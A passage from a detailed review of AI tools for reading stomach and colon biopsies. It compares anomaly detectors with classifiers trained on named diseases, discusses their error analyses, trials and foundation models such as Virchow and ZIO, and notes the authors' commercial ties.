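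The Taunton software also avoids diluting small lesions. A single tile classed as cancer with a probability above 75% is enough to label the whole case as cancer, whereas Dippel and colleagues average the highest-scoring tenth of patches. The drawback is that every extra tile is another chance of a false alarm. If one healthy tile in 1,000 were wrongly classed as adenoma or cancer, and the errors were independent, a case with 70 tiles would have a false alarm rate of:

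1 − 0.999⁷⁰ = 6.8%

That is close to the 7% false alarm rate in Taunton. The software still missed some small areas of inflammation because it worked on low-magnification images.

### Newer studies of colon biopsies

In *Evaluating the pathological and clinical implications of errors*, Evans, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) examined the mistakes of IGUANA, the software that Graham and colleagues built to separate normal colon slides from abnormal ones. IGUANA had wrongly classified 220 of 5,054 slides as normal, and pathologists were able to review 218 of these.

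IGUANA's misses include 11 slides of collagenous colitis, 10 of lymphocytic colitis, three of spirochaetosis, one of pseudomelanosis and one leiomyoma. Dippel and colleagues' anomaly detector had trouble with the same four non-tumour conditions, and leiomyomas are in principle hard for it to detect. These diseases therefore seem difficult for both patch-based and gland-based software, whether or not it is trained on labelled abnormal slides. However, Evans and colleagues list only the misses, so IGUANA may have caught most cases of each disease.

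IGUANA also missed an adenocarcinoma made up mainly of signet-ring cells and 11 hyperplastic polyps that lacked the usual saw-toothed glands. These look quite different from the common forms of the same diagnoses. A label such as "adenocarcinoma" can cover several appearances, and software trained on it may learn to recognise only the common ones. Evans and colleagues call this hidden stratification.

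Of the 129 missed cases with enough information to judge the effect on the patient, 114 (88.4%) would have made no difference, often because another biopsy from the same patient showed the disease or because the endoscopist had already removed a low-risk polyp. The other 15 patients would have come to some harm, one of them seriously. Collagenous and lymphocytic colitis made up about a tenth of the missed slides but a third of the harmful cases (five of 15), which is another reason to pay attention to how the anomaly detector performs on these two diseases.

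POLARIS, a newer system for colon polyps, was trained on 15,079 slides from the British bowel cancer screening programme. *Reliable classification of polyps based on artificial intelligence* (Julbo, Henriksen and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 10,842 archived slides from another hospital, using a plan fixed beforehand. It flagged 98.94% of the polyps with high-grade dysplasia or cancer. It also cleared 83.04% of the slides with normal tissue or low-grade tubular adenomas, and gave the same answer on two scanners 97.93% of the time. These are strong results for polyps, but reading screening slides is a narrower task than reading the mix of infections, inflammation and tumours that a general laboratory receives.

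Neither study was prospective. The most relevant trial in progress is COBIx, which compares software with pathologists' diagnoses of large-bowel biopsies in England and Scotland. The ISRCTN registry entry, *COBIx* (2024), lists a final enrolment of 10,594. The trial planned to enrol about 1,000 patients prospectively and take the rest from archives, with rare diseases added deliberately. The prospective part should also measure how long pathologists spend on normal biopsies, a question the stomach and colon studies above leave unanswered. The trial was due to end in June 2026, and the registry entry, last edited that month, had no results.

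### Can the accuracy figures be compared?

The 100% sensitivity in Wales and the 95.0% AUROC in Berlin don't show that labelled training is better, because sensitivity depends on a threshold and AUROC does not. The Welsh study also reports an AUROC of 98.6% for its cancer group, close to the 97.7% for stomach cancers in Berlin. But these two figures aren't directly comparable either, because the Welsh group includes high-grade dysplasia and the two studies compared cancers against different sets of slides.

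More importantly, the two tests involved different tasks. The Welsh software was tested on routine patients, looking for conditions it had been trained on. The Berlin model had to identify 33 stomach diagnoses without labelled examples, and many of those diagnoses came from slides the team had chosen because they were unusual.

A made-up example shows how misleading a direct comparison can be. Suppose 100 patients have a disease worth finding, 80 of them with a listed disease and 20 with an unlisted one:

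| | Listed diseases found | Unlisted diseases found | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled system | 78 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 82 |
| Anomaly detector | 70 of 80 | 17 of 20 | 87 |

A study of the labelled system would report a sensitivity of 97.5% for listed diseases. The anomaly detector's overall sensitivity would be only 87%, yet it would find more of the patients. If 95 patients had a listed disease and five had an unlisted one, then at the same rates the labelled system would find about 94 of them and the anomaly detector 87. Which system is better therefore depends on how common unlisted diseases are and how well each system detects them.

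None of these studies fairly compares systems trained on named diseases with systems trained without them. A fair comparison would run both on the same consecutive biopsies, set their thresholds to produce the same number of false alarms, and count the named diseases separately from all others.

Apart from accuracy, the two approaches differ in what they need and what they offer:

| | Trained on named diseases | Anomaly detection |
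|---|---|---|
| Labels needed | Examples of every listed disease, often outlined | Slides known to show frequent findings, plus slides of other organs |
| What the pathologist gets | A named finding and a heatmap | A score and a heatmap, without a name |
| Typical misses | Unlisted diseases and unusual forms of listed ones | Changes that look much like frequent findings |
| Typical false alarms | Inflammation that resembles a tumour | Damaged tissue or an unfamiliar stain |
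| Adding a disease | Collect examples and retrain | Often nothing, if it looks different enough |

An alert that names low-grade dysplasia is much more useful to a pathologist than a high anomaly score, because only the name indicates what to look for and how urgent the case is.

### Using both

A laboratory could run both systems and have a pathologist read any biopsy that either one flags. The labelled system would catch and name the common cancers, while the anomaly detector would look for everything else. After their experience with the MALT lymphoma, Aslam and colleagues suggest a similar combination of detectors for specific lesions, a check on image quality and a general detector of abnormal tissue.

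The main drawback of using both systems would be false alarms. In Wales, the labelled system wrongly flagged about 6% of cases without a listed finding. At 95% sensitivity, the Berlin anomaly detector flagged 27% of stomach slides with frequent findings. If these rates held in one laboratory, the two systems together would flag between 27% and 33% of ordinary biopsies, and nearly all of the extra reading would come from the anomaly detector. The laboratory could raise the anomaly threshold, since the labelled system would already cover the common cancers, but it would then miss some of the unlisted diseases that the second system was added to find.

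Combining IGUANA with the anomaly detector helps more if they miss different biopsies. If each misses 10% of diseased biopsies, both miss only 1% when their misses are independent, but 10% when they miss the same ones. The overlap between their misses suggests that combining them would help far more with neuroendocrine tumours than with collagenous colitis.

A single model can also both recognise known conditions and flag unfamiliar ones. The system in *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* was trained on healthy rodent liver and several known kinds of damage, and flagged tissue that differed greatly from all of them. It flagged dying cells, which the researchers had kept out of training. It also flagged staining artefacts, so a pathologist would still have to work out which alarms matter. Nobody appears to have tested such a model on human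 stomach or colon biopsies.

### Authorisation and commercial interests

Health Technology Wales notes that Ibex Gastric has a CE mark, which lets its maker sell it as a diagnostic test in the European Union, and is certified under the rules of the MHRA, the British medicines and devices regulator. The certification covers only stomach tissue, so the Welsh team left out the colon and duodenal tissue on the same patients' slides.

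Authorisation does not mean that a health service has endorsed the product. Health Technology Wales found no peer-reviewed study of Ibex Gastric in February 2025 and decided not to carry out a full appraisal (*AI-assisted pathology for gastric cancer biopsies*, 2025). The 2026 study partly fills that gap in the evidence.

It is less clear whether any AI tool is authorised for stomach or colon biopsies in the United States. *AI Tools for Pathology* (Schulz, 2026), a set of lecture slides from March, names authorised tools for prostate biopsies and cervical cell samples but none for the stomach or colon. The slides cover only a selection of tools, so an authorised stomach or colon tool may still exist.

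Ibex Gastric supports a pathologist, who makes the final diagnosis. It is unclear whether any regulator allows software to report stomach or colon biopsies without a pathologist. The COBIx trial is meant to provide evidence for letting software do this with normal colon biopsies. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review from September 2026, describes sorting and decision support as closer to use than fully automatic diagnosis.

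It is also unclear whether any hospital uses the Berlin and Munich system or a successor. The Korean laboratory had already used its software to check hundreds of thousands of reported slides, so Dippel's 2025 view that pathology AI had not reached routine diagnosis was too broad.

Companies have a stake in several of these studies. At least five of the Welsh study's 13 authors work for Ibex. Ibex was also one of five companies sharing £1 million from a cancer innovation fund, which the Welsh Government paid for together with Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (Welsh Government, 2025). The Korean team included staff of the Seegene Medical Foundation, which developed and uses the software. The National Institute for Health and Care Research funds COBIx with public money, but a company called Histofy owns the algorithm, according to the University of Warwick. The study of IGUANA's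 errors also lists Histofy as an affiliation. An independent test would be more convincing, especially one that also counted the diseases missing from each system's list, although these ties don't make the results wrong.

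## Do newer pathology foundation models detect unfamiliar diseases better?

Newer foundation models detect cancer better than CTransPath, the network that Dippel and colleagues adapted, and at least one can detect cancers it had no labelled examples of. There is much less evidence that they detect subtle conditions such as collagenous colitis. The main later studies did not test Dippel and colleagues' model or use their slides, so we can only estimate from other tissues how much a newer network would help with stomach and colon biopsies.

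Developers now train pathology foundation models on far more slides than before, and often also on text that describes the images.

### Training on 1.5 million slides

CTransPath's developers trained it on about 32,000 slides. *A foundation model for clinical-grade computational pathology and rare cancers detection* (Vorontsov, Bozkurt and colleagues, 2024) describes Virchow, a model trained on almost 1.5 million slides from about 120,000 patients at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. Virchow has 632 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), about twice as many as the largest earlier pathology models.

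The training needs no diagnoses. One network, the student, receives a cropped or partly hidden version of a patch and is trained to produce the same embedding as a second network, the teacher, whose parameters are a slowly updated average of the student's. To match the teacher, the student must infer what the hidden tissue probably looks like, so it learns how tissue is usually arranged.

Vorontsov and colleagues then trained a smaller network to predict from Virchow's embeddings whether a specimen contained cancer, using only the labels "cancer" and "no cancer". They repeated this with embeddings from CTransPath and two other pathology models, UNI and Phikon, and tested all four versions on 6,142 specimens covering 16 types of cancer. About half came from other hospitals. The table gives AUROCs in per cent for all the cancers together and for the two most difficult types.

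| Embeddings | All cancers | Cervical cancer | Bone cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow | 95.0 | 87.5 | 84.1 |
| UNI | 94.0 | 83.0 | 81.3 |
| Phikon | 93.2 | 81.0 | 82.2 |
| CTransPath | 90.7 | 75.3 | 72.8 |

Replacing CTransPath with Virchow cut the share of wrongly ranked pairs from 9.3% to 5.0%, a 46% reduction. At a threshold that gave 95% sensitivity, specificity rose from 52.3% to 72.5%. In 1,000 specimens without cancer, that would mean 275 false alarms instead of 477.

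UNI came within a point of Virchow overall, so most of the improvement over CTransPath does not require training on 1.5 million slides. Across the four models, AUROC rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of the number of parameters, while extra training images brought diminishing returns. The models also differ in their training methods, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of size.

Virchow's AUROC was 93.7% for the seven rare cancers combined. "Rare" means fewer than 15 new cases a year per 100,000 people in the United States, a definition that includes stomach cancer. Such cancers can still have plenty of labelled examples in the training set, so the 93.7% mostly doesn't measure how well the detector handles unfamiliar disease.

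A pathologist also reviewed the detector's errors on a separate set of slides. Of 42 missed cancers, 19 were on slides with only small areas of tumour, 4 had very subtle signs of malignancy, and 11 had a reasonable amount of visible cancer but were missed for no obvious reason. Of 94 false alarms, 50 were lesions that can turn into cancer, which a laboratory would usually want to know about, and 16 were artefacts such as folds and crushed cells.

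Small lesions and artefacts also cause problems for the biopsy model, despite its much larger network. Virchow also works on small patches at 20x magnification, so changes visible only across many glands may remain difficult for it to detect.

### Was the biopsy model alone in detecting cancers zero-shot?

The biopsy team has claimed that no other published tool could detect a wide range of cancers zero-shot. That claim is hard to accept without qualification because Virchow was published in July 2024, three months before the biopsy study appeared in *NEJM AI*.

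Virchow's detector was trained on labelled examples of most of the 16 cancers, so it was not zero-shot for those. But about a fifth of the test specimens contained tissue absent from its training data, including cervix and testis. Its training data also included no cancers of the blood or lymphatic system, yet it detected lymphomas in lymph nodes and prostates. In lymph nodes, it detected two of four types of lymphoma better than a commercial product designed to find breast cancer there. That is impressive because lymphomas look quite different from the carcinomas that make up most other cancers. However, the lymph node test had only 48 lymphoma specimens, so the results for each type are uncertain.

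Detecting lymphoma without training on labelled lymphomas fits the usual definition of zero-shot. Unlike the biopsy model, however, the detector had learned what malignancy generally looks like from thousands of labelled cancers. The biopsy team's claim therefore holds only for a tool trained without labels that mark cancer as abnormal.

The biopsy model is also meant to detect a wider range of diseases. Virchow's detector learned to give low scores to everything that is not cancer, including colitis, infections and drug damage. Even a perfect cancer detector would give low scores to the slides of inflamed tissue that make up about half of Berlin's infrequent colon findings.

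Virchow's general cancer detector was a proof of concept, and specialised products still beat it on some common tasks. Paige, which led Virchow's development, also makes a prostate cancer detector that reached an AUROC of 99.5%, compared with 98.0% for the general detector. But the prostate product was trained on 66,713 tissue blocks, and the general detector on only 2,829 prostate specimens. Virchow's main practical advantage may be that detectors built on it need fewer labels.

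### Matching images to words

Virchow learned from images alone. Other developers train an image network and a text network together so that a patch of tissue and its description get more similar embeddings than a mismatched pair. One such model, CONCH, learned from 1.17 million captioned images. TITAN, a related model, produces a single embedding for a whole slide.

This makes it possible to search for something by describing it. Sinha and colleagues wrote descriptions of tumour, lymphocytes and other tissue, and used CONCH and TITAN, without further training, to compare them with slides from patients with head and neck cancer. For 199 patients whose cancer had spread to lymph nodes, the slide each model ranked highest always came from an affected node. On average, fewer than four of a patient's roughly 20 slides came from affected nodes, so a random choice would have been right about one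 time in five.

The test was easier than diagnosis, because every patient was already known to have cancer and the models only had to find the right slide. More importantly, someone had to specify "tumour" as the target. A pathologist could add a description of sevelamer damage or spirochaetosis without collecting any slides, which would be very useful for rare diseases, but this approach would not cover a disease that nobody had thought to describe.

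### One description and one slide

Kahya and colleagues avoid this problem by describing only the familiar conditions. Their method, ZIO, published in August 2026, flags any slide that does not resemble those conditions.

For each familiar condition, the software computes two embeddings, one from written descriptions and one from a single example slide. It averages them and rescales the result to length 1:

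w = normalised [½ w_image + ½ w_text]

The similarity between a new slide's embedding z and each w is their cosine similarity. ZIO keeps the highest:

s(z) = largest of z · w₁, z · w₂, …

Unlike the biopsy model's score, this score is low when a slide is unfamiliar. Suppose the example slide for lung adenocarcinoma has the embedding (0.6, 0.8) and the description has (1, 0). Their average is (0.8, 0.4), or (0.89, 0.45) after rescaling. A new slide at (0.8, 0.6) has a similarity of 0.98 to the rescaled average, while one at (0, 1) has a similarity of 0.45. If neither new slide is more similar to the other familiar condition, these similarities are their scores, and a threshold of 0.70 would flag the slide at (0, 1).

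Averaging protects against an unusual example or a poor description. When Kahya and colleagues used only an example slide to separate lung cancers from pancreatic cancers, the mean AUROC was 96.3%, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points across choices of slide. Adding the description raised the mean to 97.2% and reduced the standard deviation to 1.8 points. Descriptions alone gave an AUROC of 14.7%, far worse than chance, when the familiar slides were stained for specific proteins and the unfamiliar ones were H&E slides of brain tumours. ZIO scored 99.6% on the same task.

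The most relevant test treated two common lung cancers, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, as familiar and other lung diseases as unfamiliar. The table compares the AUROCs (in per cent) of ZIO and two of the older methods.

| Method | Benign changes, such as calcification (382 slides) | Benign changes that resemble cancer (341 slides) | Rare lung cancers (115 slides) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZIO | 97.59 | 97.34 | 87.04 |
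| Mahalanobis distance | 72.33 | 74.41 | 79.68 |
| Outlier exposure | 75.15 | 81.77 | 69.44 |

ZIO did much better than the alternatives, but its results were weakest on rare cancers. It ranked about one pair in eight wrongly when a rare lung cancer was compared with a common one. The rare cancers occur in the same organ as the familiar ones and share many of their features, so they are a good test of how well the method distinguishes similar cancers.

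The two high scores are less relevant to gut biopsies than they seem. ZIO's familiar slides were cancers and most of its unfamiliar slides were benign, whereas a biopsy laboratory needs to find cancers and other diseases among mostly harmless tissue. Swapping which group counts as normal can change the result a great deal. Cui, Zheng and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Quantitative benchmarking of anomaly detection methods in digital pathology images* by drawing circles on images of normal colon tissue. The average AUROC of 23 detectors was 79.2% when densely packed circles counted as normal and sparse ones as abnormal, but fell to 55.1% when the labels were swapped.

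The lung slides also came from different archives. The common cancers were from TCGA, the benign changes from GTEx and the rare cancers from a screening trial, so differences in slide preparation may have made some of these groups easier to tell apart.

ZIO also did well with few examples. With seven rare brain tumours as the familiar conditions and 118 other tumour types as the unfamiliar ones, it reached 92.6% using one example slide per familiar tumour and 93.8% using ten. But at a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar slides, it also accepted 28% of the unfamiliar ones, which would be far too many for software that clears slides without a pathologist.

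These brain tumour results used TITAN's whole-slide embeddings. With CONCH's patch embeddings, the AUROC was only 74.9%. Kahya and colleagues suggest that patches may lack the surrounding tissue needed to tell similar tumours apart. If so, whole-slide embeddings might also help detect distorted glands and leiomyomas in gut biopsies, though a tiny lesion might barely change an embedding of the entire slide.

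### Why ZIO's comparison does not settle the case against outlier exposure

Outlier exposure did badly in Kahya and colleagues' lung tests, especially on rare cancers, but their version differed greatly from Dippel and colleagues'.

Their auxiliary set contained 516 slides from a single collection of kidney cancers. A network can learn to separate lung cancer from kidney cancer without learning what distinguishes common lung cancers from rare ones. Rare lung cancers presumably look more like other lung cancers than like kidney cancers, so the network is likely to classify them as familiar. The biopsy team used auxiliary slides from many organs, and their system did worse on colon slides when the auxiliary slides came only from kidney.

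The networks also differed. Dippel and colleagues trained theirs on millions of patches and could adjust how it processed the images. Kahya and colleagues reduced each slide to an embedding, then trained a classifier on the embeddings. They used ResNet-18 as the classifier, although it was designed for images, because many of the older methods were built around it. They acknowledge that pathology researchers more often use simpler classifiers at this stage.

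This choice may have weakened the older methods in general. Most of them depend on a classifier trained to distinguish the two lung cancers, and this training can discard information that doesn't help tell them apart. Li and colleagues found the same problem with photographs. ZIO avoids this loss by using the foundation model's embeddings directly.

The same applies to nearest neighbours, which scored 80.9% at separating pancreatic cancers from lung cancers, compared with 96.6% for ZIO. Kahya and colleagues measured distances inside the lung cancer classifier, whereas the biopsy team measured them between the original embeddings. A fairer comparison would give ZIO, nearest neighbours and outlier exposure the same frequent gut findings, and use auxiliary slides prepared in the same laboratory from several organs.

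### Adding words for abnormal tissue

ZIO uses words only to describe what is familiar, whereas Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Normal and Abnormal Pathology Knowledge-Augmented Vision-Language Model for Anomaly Detection*, used words to describe disease as well. They cite the biopsy study as evidence that rare diseases matter but do not test its method.

Their detector looks for cancer that has spread to lymph nodes. A pathologist helped to choose 92 terms for normal tissue and 48 for abnormal tissue, such as clusters of tumour cells breaking away from a gland. For each patch, CONCH measures how well every term matches. A small network then combines the image with the normal terms to give one embedding, h_N, and with the abnormal terms to give another, h_A. Training uses only normal lymph nodes and records the average of each embedding, m_N and m_A. The anomaly score measures how far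 a new patch is from both averages:

s = [1 − cos(h_N, m_N)] + [1 − cos(h_A, m_A)]

The abnormal terms are useful even though the training images contain no disease. Normal patches will match "tumour cells" poorly and to a fairly consistent degree, so a patch with a metastasis should deviate from that pattern.

On 115 slides of lymph nodes from near the stomach, the detector reached an AUROC of 99.7%. The terms contributed little, since a version that used only the images reached 99.0%. When Song and colleagues tested the detector on breast cancer patients' lymph nodes from other hospitals, the terms helped more, raising the AUROC from 78.6% to 85.9%. The best competing method reached 71.6% on those slides.

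Those figures use only the highest-scoring patch on each slide. When Song and colleagues averaged the top 1% of patches instead, the AUROC on the breast cancer patients' nodes fell to 77.0%, and adding the terms no longer helped. For large metastases alone, both methods gave at least 97%, so the main difficulty was small metastases, which averaging made harder to detect. This matters for the biopsy model, which averages the top 10%.

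The detector was tested on only one kind of disease, and the terms were chosen with that disease in mind. The results show that a description can replace labelled images when pathologists know what they are looking for. They provide little evidence about whether 48 abnormal terms would help detect a disease that none of them describes.

### Detectors without a pathology foundation model

Cui and colleagues compared 23 detectors and showed how poorly general methods can work on real tissue. They trained each detector only on normal images and included neither outlier exposure nor a pathology foundation model. No method was best throughout. Methods that compare embeddings averaged an AUROC of 69.2%, while those that redraw the image averaged 56.4%. Dippel and colleagues also found that methods that compare embeddings did better than those that redraw the image on stomach and colon biopsies.

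One dataset contained colon biopsies from 16 people with Crohn's disease and 53 healthy people. The detectors averaged 76.7% when each image covered a large area and 64.0% when the researchers divided the same area into smaller images and combined the scores. Cui and colleagues attribute the difference to the wider view, which makes the arrangement of the glands and the pattern of inflammation easier to recognise. This supports the biopsy team's plan to combine several magnifications and suggests that a better embedding of a small patch would solve only part of the problem.

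A general-purpose image model can work well if developers adapt it to the tissue. *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (February 2026) started with DINOv2, a model trained on ordinary photographs. The researchers added a small number of parameters and trained them on mouse liver slides with healthy tissue and eight kinds of damage outlined. They excluded two other categories, dying cells and artefacts, from training.

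The system classed 0.16% of abnormal tissue as healthy and wrongly flagged 0.35% of healthy tissue. Of the tissue in the two held-out categories, it marked 89.4% as unfamiliar, misidentified 10.5% as a known kind of damage and classed 0.1% as healthy. It would therefore have alerted a pathologist to nearly all of this tissue.

Much of this depended on setting a separate threshold for each known condition. With a single threshold, the system marked 28.1% of the known damage as unfamiliar. Separate thresholds reduced this to 3.6%, but they also made the system more likely to mistake the held-out categories for known damage. Separate thresholds could suit stomach biopsies, where a patch with autoimmune gastritis may normally score higher than a patch of healthy lining. A second model would first have to identify which common finding was most likely, and the laboratory would then apply that finding's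 threshold.

These error rates are much lower than the biopsy model's, but the task was much narrower. The slides came from one organ in one species, and the held-out material consisted of 78 outlined areas. Artefacts such as folds and blurred regions are also easy to distinguish from living tissue. The system still flagged some healthy liver that was low in glycogen, a stored sugar, because most of the healthy training tissue had plenty of it.

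The researchers rejected outlier exposure because it needs a set of outliers to train on. That objection is reasonable for a laboratory that studies only mouse livers, but weaker for a hospital, whose archives already contain slides of many organs.

### Why dysplasia stayed hard in 19 models

A model with better embeddings may still fail to recognise early disease, even when it has labelled examples. Kazemi, Schüffler and colleagues tested this in a 2026 *npj Digital Medicine* study of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the lower oesophagus that occasionally leads to cancer. Patients have repeated biopsies so that doctors can catch dysplasia before it turns into cancer. *Nineteen Foundation Models and Barrett's Esophagus* (Maier, 2026) describes the study in detail.

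The team compared 19 pathology foundation models on 3,528 slides from 790 patients at 21 German centres. For each model, they trained a classifier to sort slides into normal tissue, Barrett's without dysplasia, Barrett's with dysplasia and cancer. The best model reached an AUROC of about 90%, compared with 81% for an older general-purpose network. Combining the five best models raised the AUROC only to 90.7%, which is probably slightly too high because the team chose the five using the same data on which they tested the combination.

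The combined model recognised these shares of each group:

| Diagnosis | Share of all slides | Correctly recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Normal tissue | 41% | About 80% |
| Barrett's without dysplasia | 48% | 84% |
| Barrett's with dysplasia | 4% | 52% |
| Cancer | 7% | 63% |

The model labelled about a quarter of the slides with dysplasia as Barrett's without dysplasia, which could leave a patient waiting too long for the next endoscopy. It labelled another fifth as cancer, which matters less for a system that only decides which slides need urgent attention. If a label of either dysplasia or cancer counts as an alert, the model flagged about 72% of the slides with dysplasia, up from 52% when only a dysplasia label counts, but still missed more than one in four.

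Dysplasia was difficult to classify partly because only 145 slides showed it, so the classifier had few examples. Dysplasia also lies between two other categories, with no sharp change in appearance at either boundary. Pathologists often disagree about where those boundaries are, so another expert might have agreed with the model on some of the slides counted as errors. A larger foundation model can help with the shortage of examples, but it cannot resolve disagreements about the correct diagnosis.

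The classifiers were trained on all four categories, so this did not test whether the models can detect unfamiliar disease. An anomaly detector using the same embeddings would have to find dysplasia without labelled examples, which is harder. The slides also came from tissue preserved with a different chemical from the formalin most hospitals use, so the models might perform differently in routine work.

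### What would a newer network change in the biopsy system?

Nearest-neighbour scoring would probably benefit most from a newer foundation model, and a hospital could replace CTransPath with one without training anything. Outlier exposure might gain less, since it depends less on the network it starts from. If nearest-neighbour scoring improved enough, a laboratory might not need auxiliary slides.

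Atlas 2, a family of pathology foundation models from January 2026, is an obvious candidate. Dippel, Klauschen and several other members of the biopsy team are among its authors. They could compute new embeddings for the slides they already have and repeat the Berlin and Munich tests, especially on the four colon conditions that the original model detected badly.

Researchers testing Atlas 2 on the biopsy study's infrequent diseases would first need to check whether the model's training images included them. The Mayo Clinic, the Charité and the company Aignostics jointly developed the earlier Atlas model. If Atlas 2 was also trained on slides from the Charité's archives, it could have seen some of these diseases already. As with CTransPath, that could make them easier to separate from ordinary tissue. The concern applies to any model trained on millions of slides, because the more tissue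 a model has processed, the harder it is to find a disease that is new to it.
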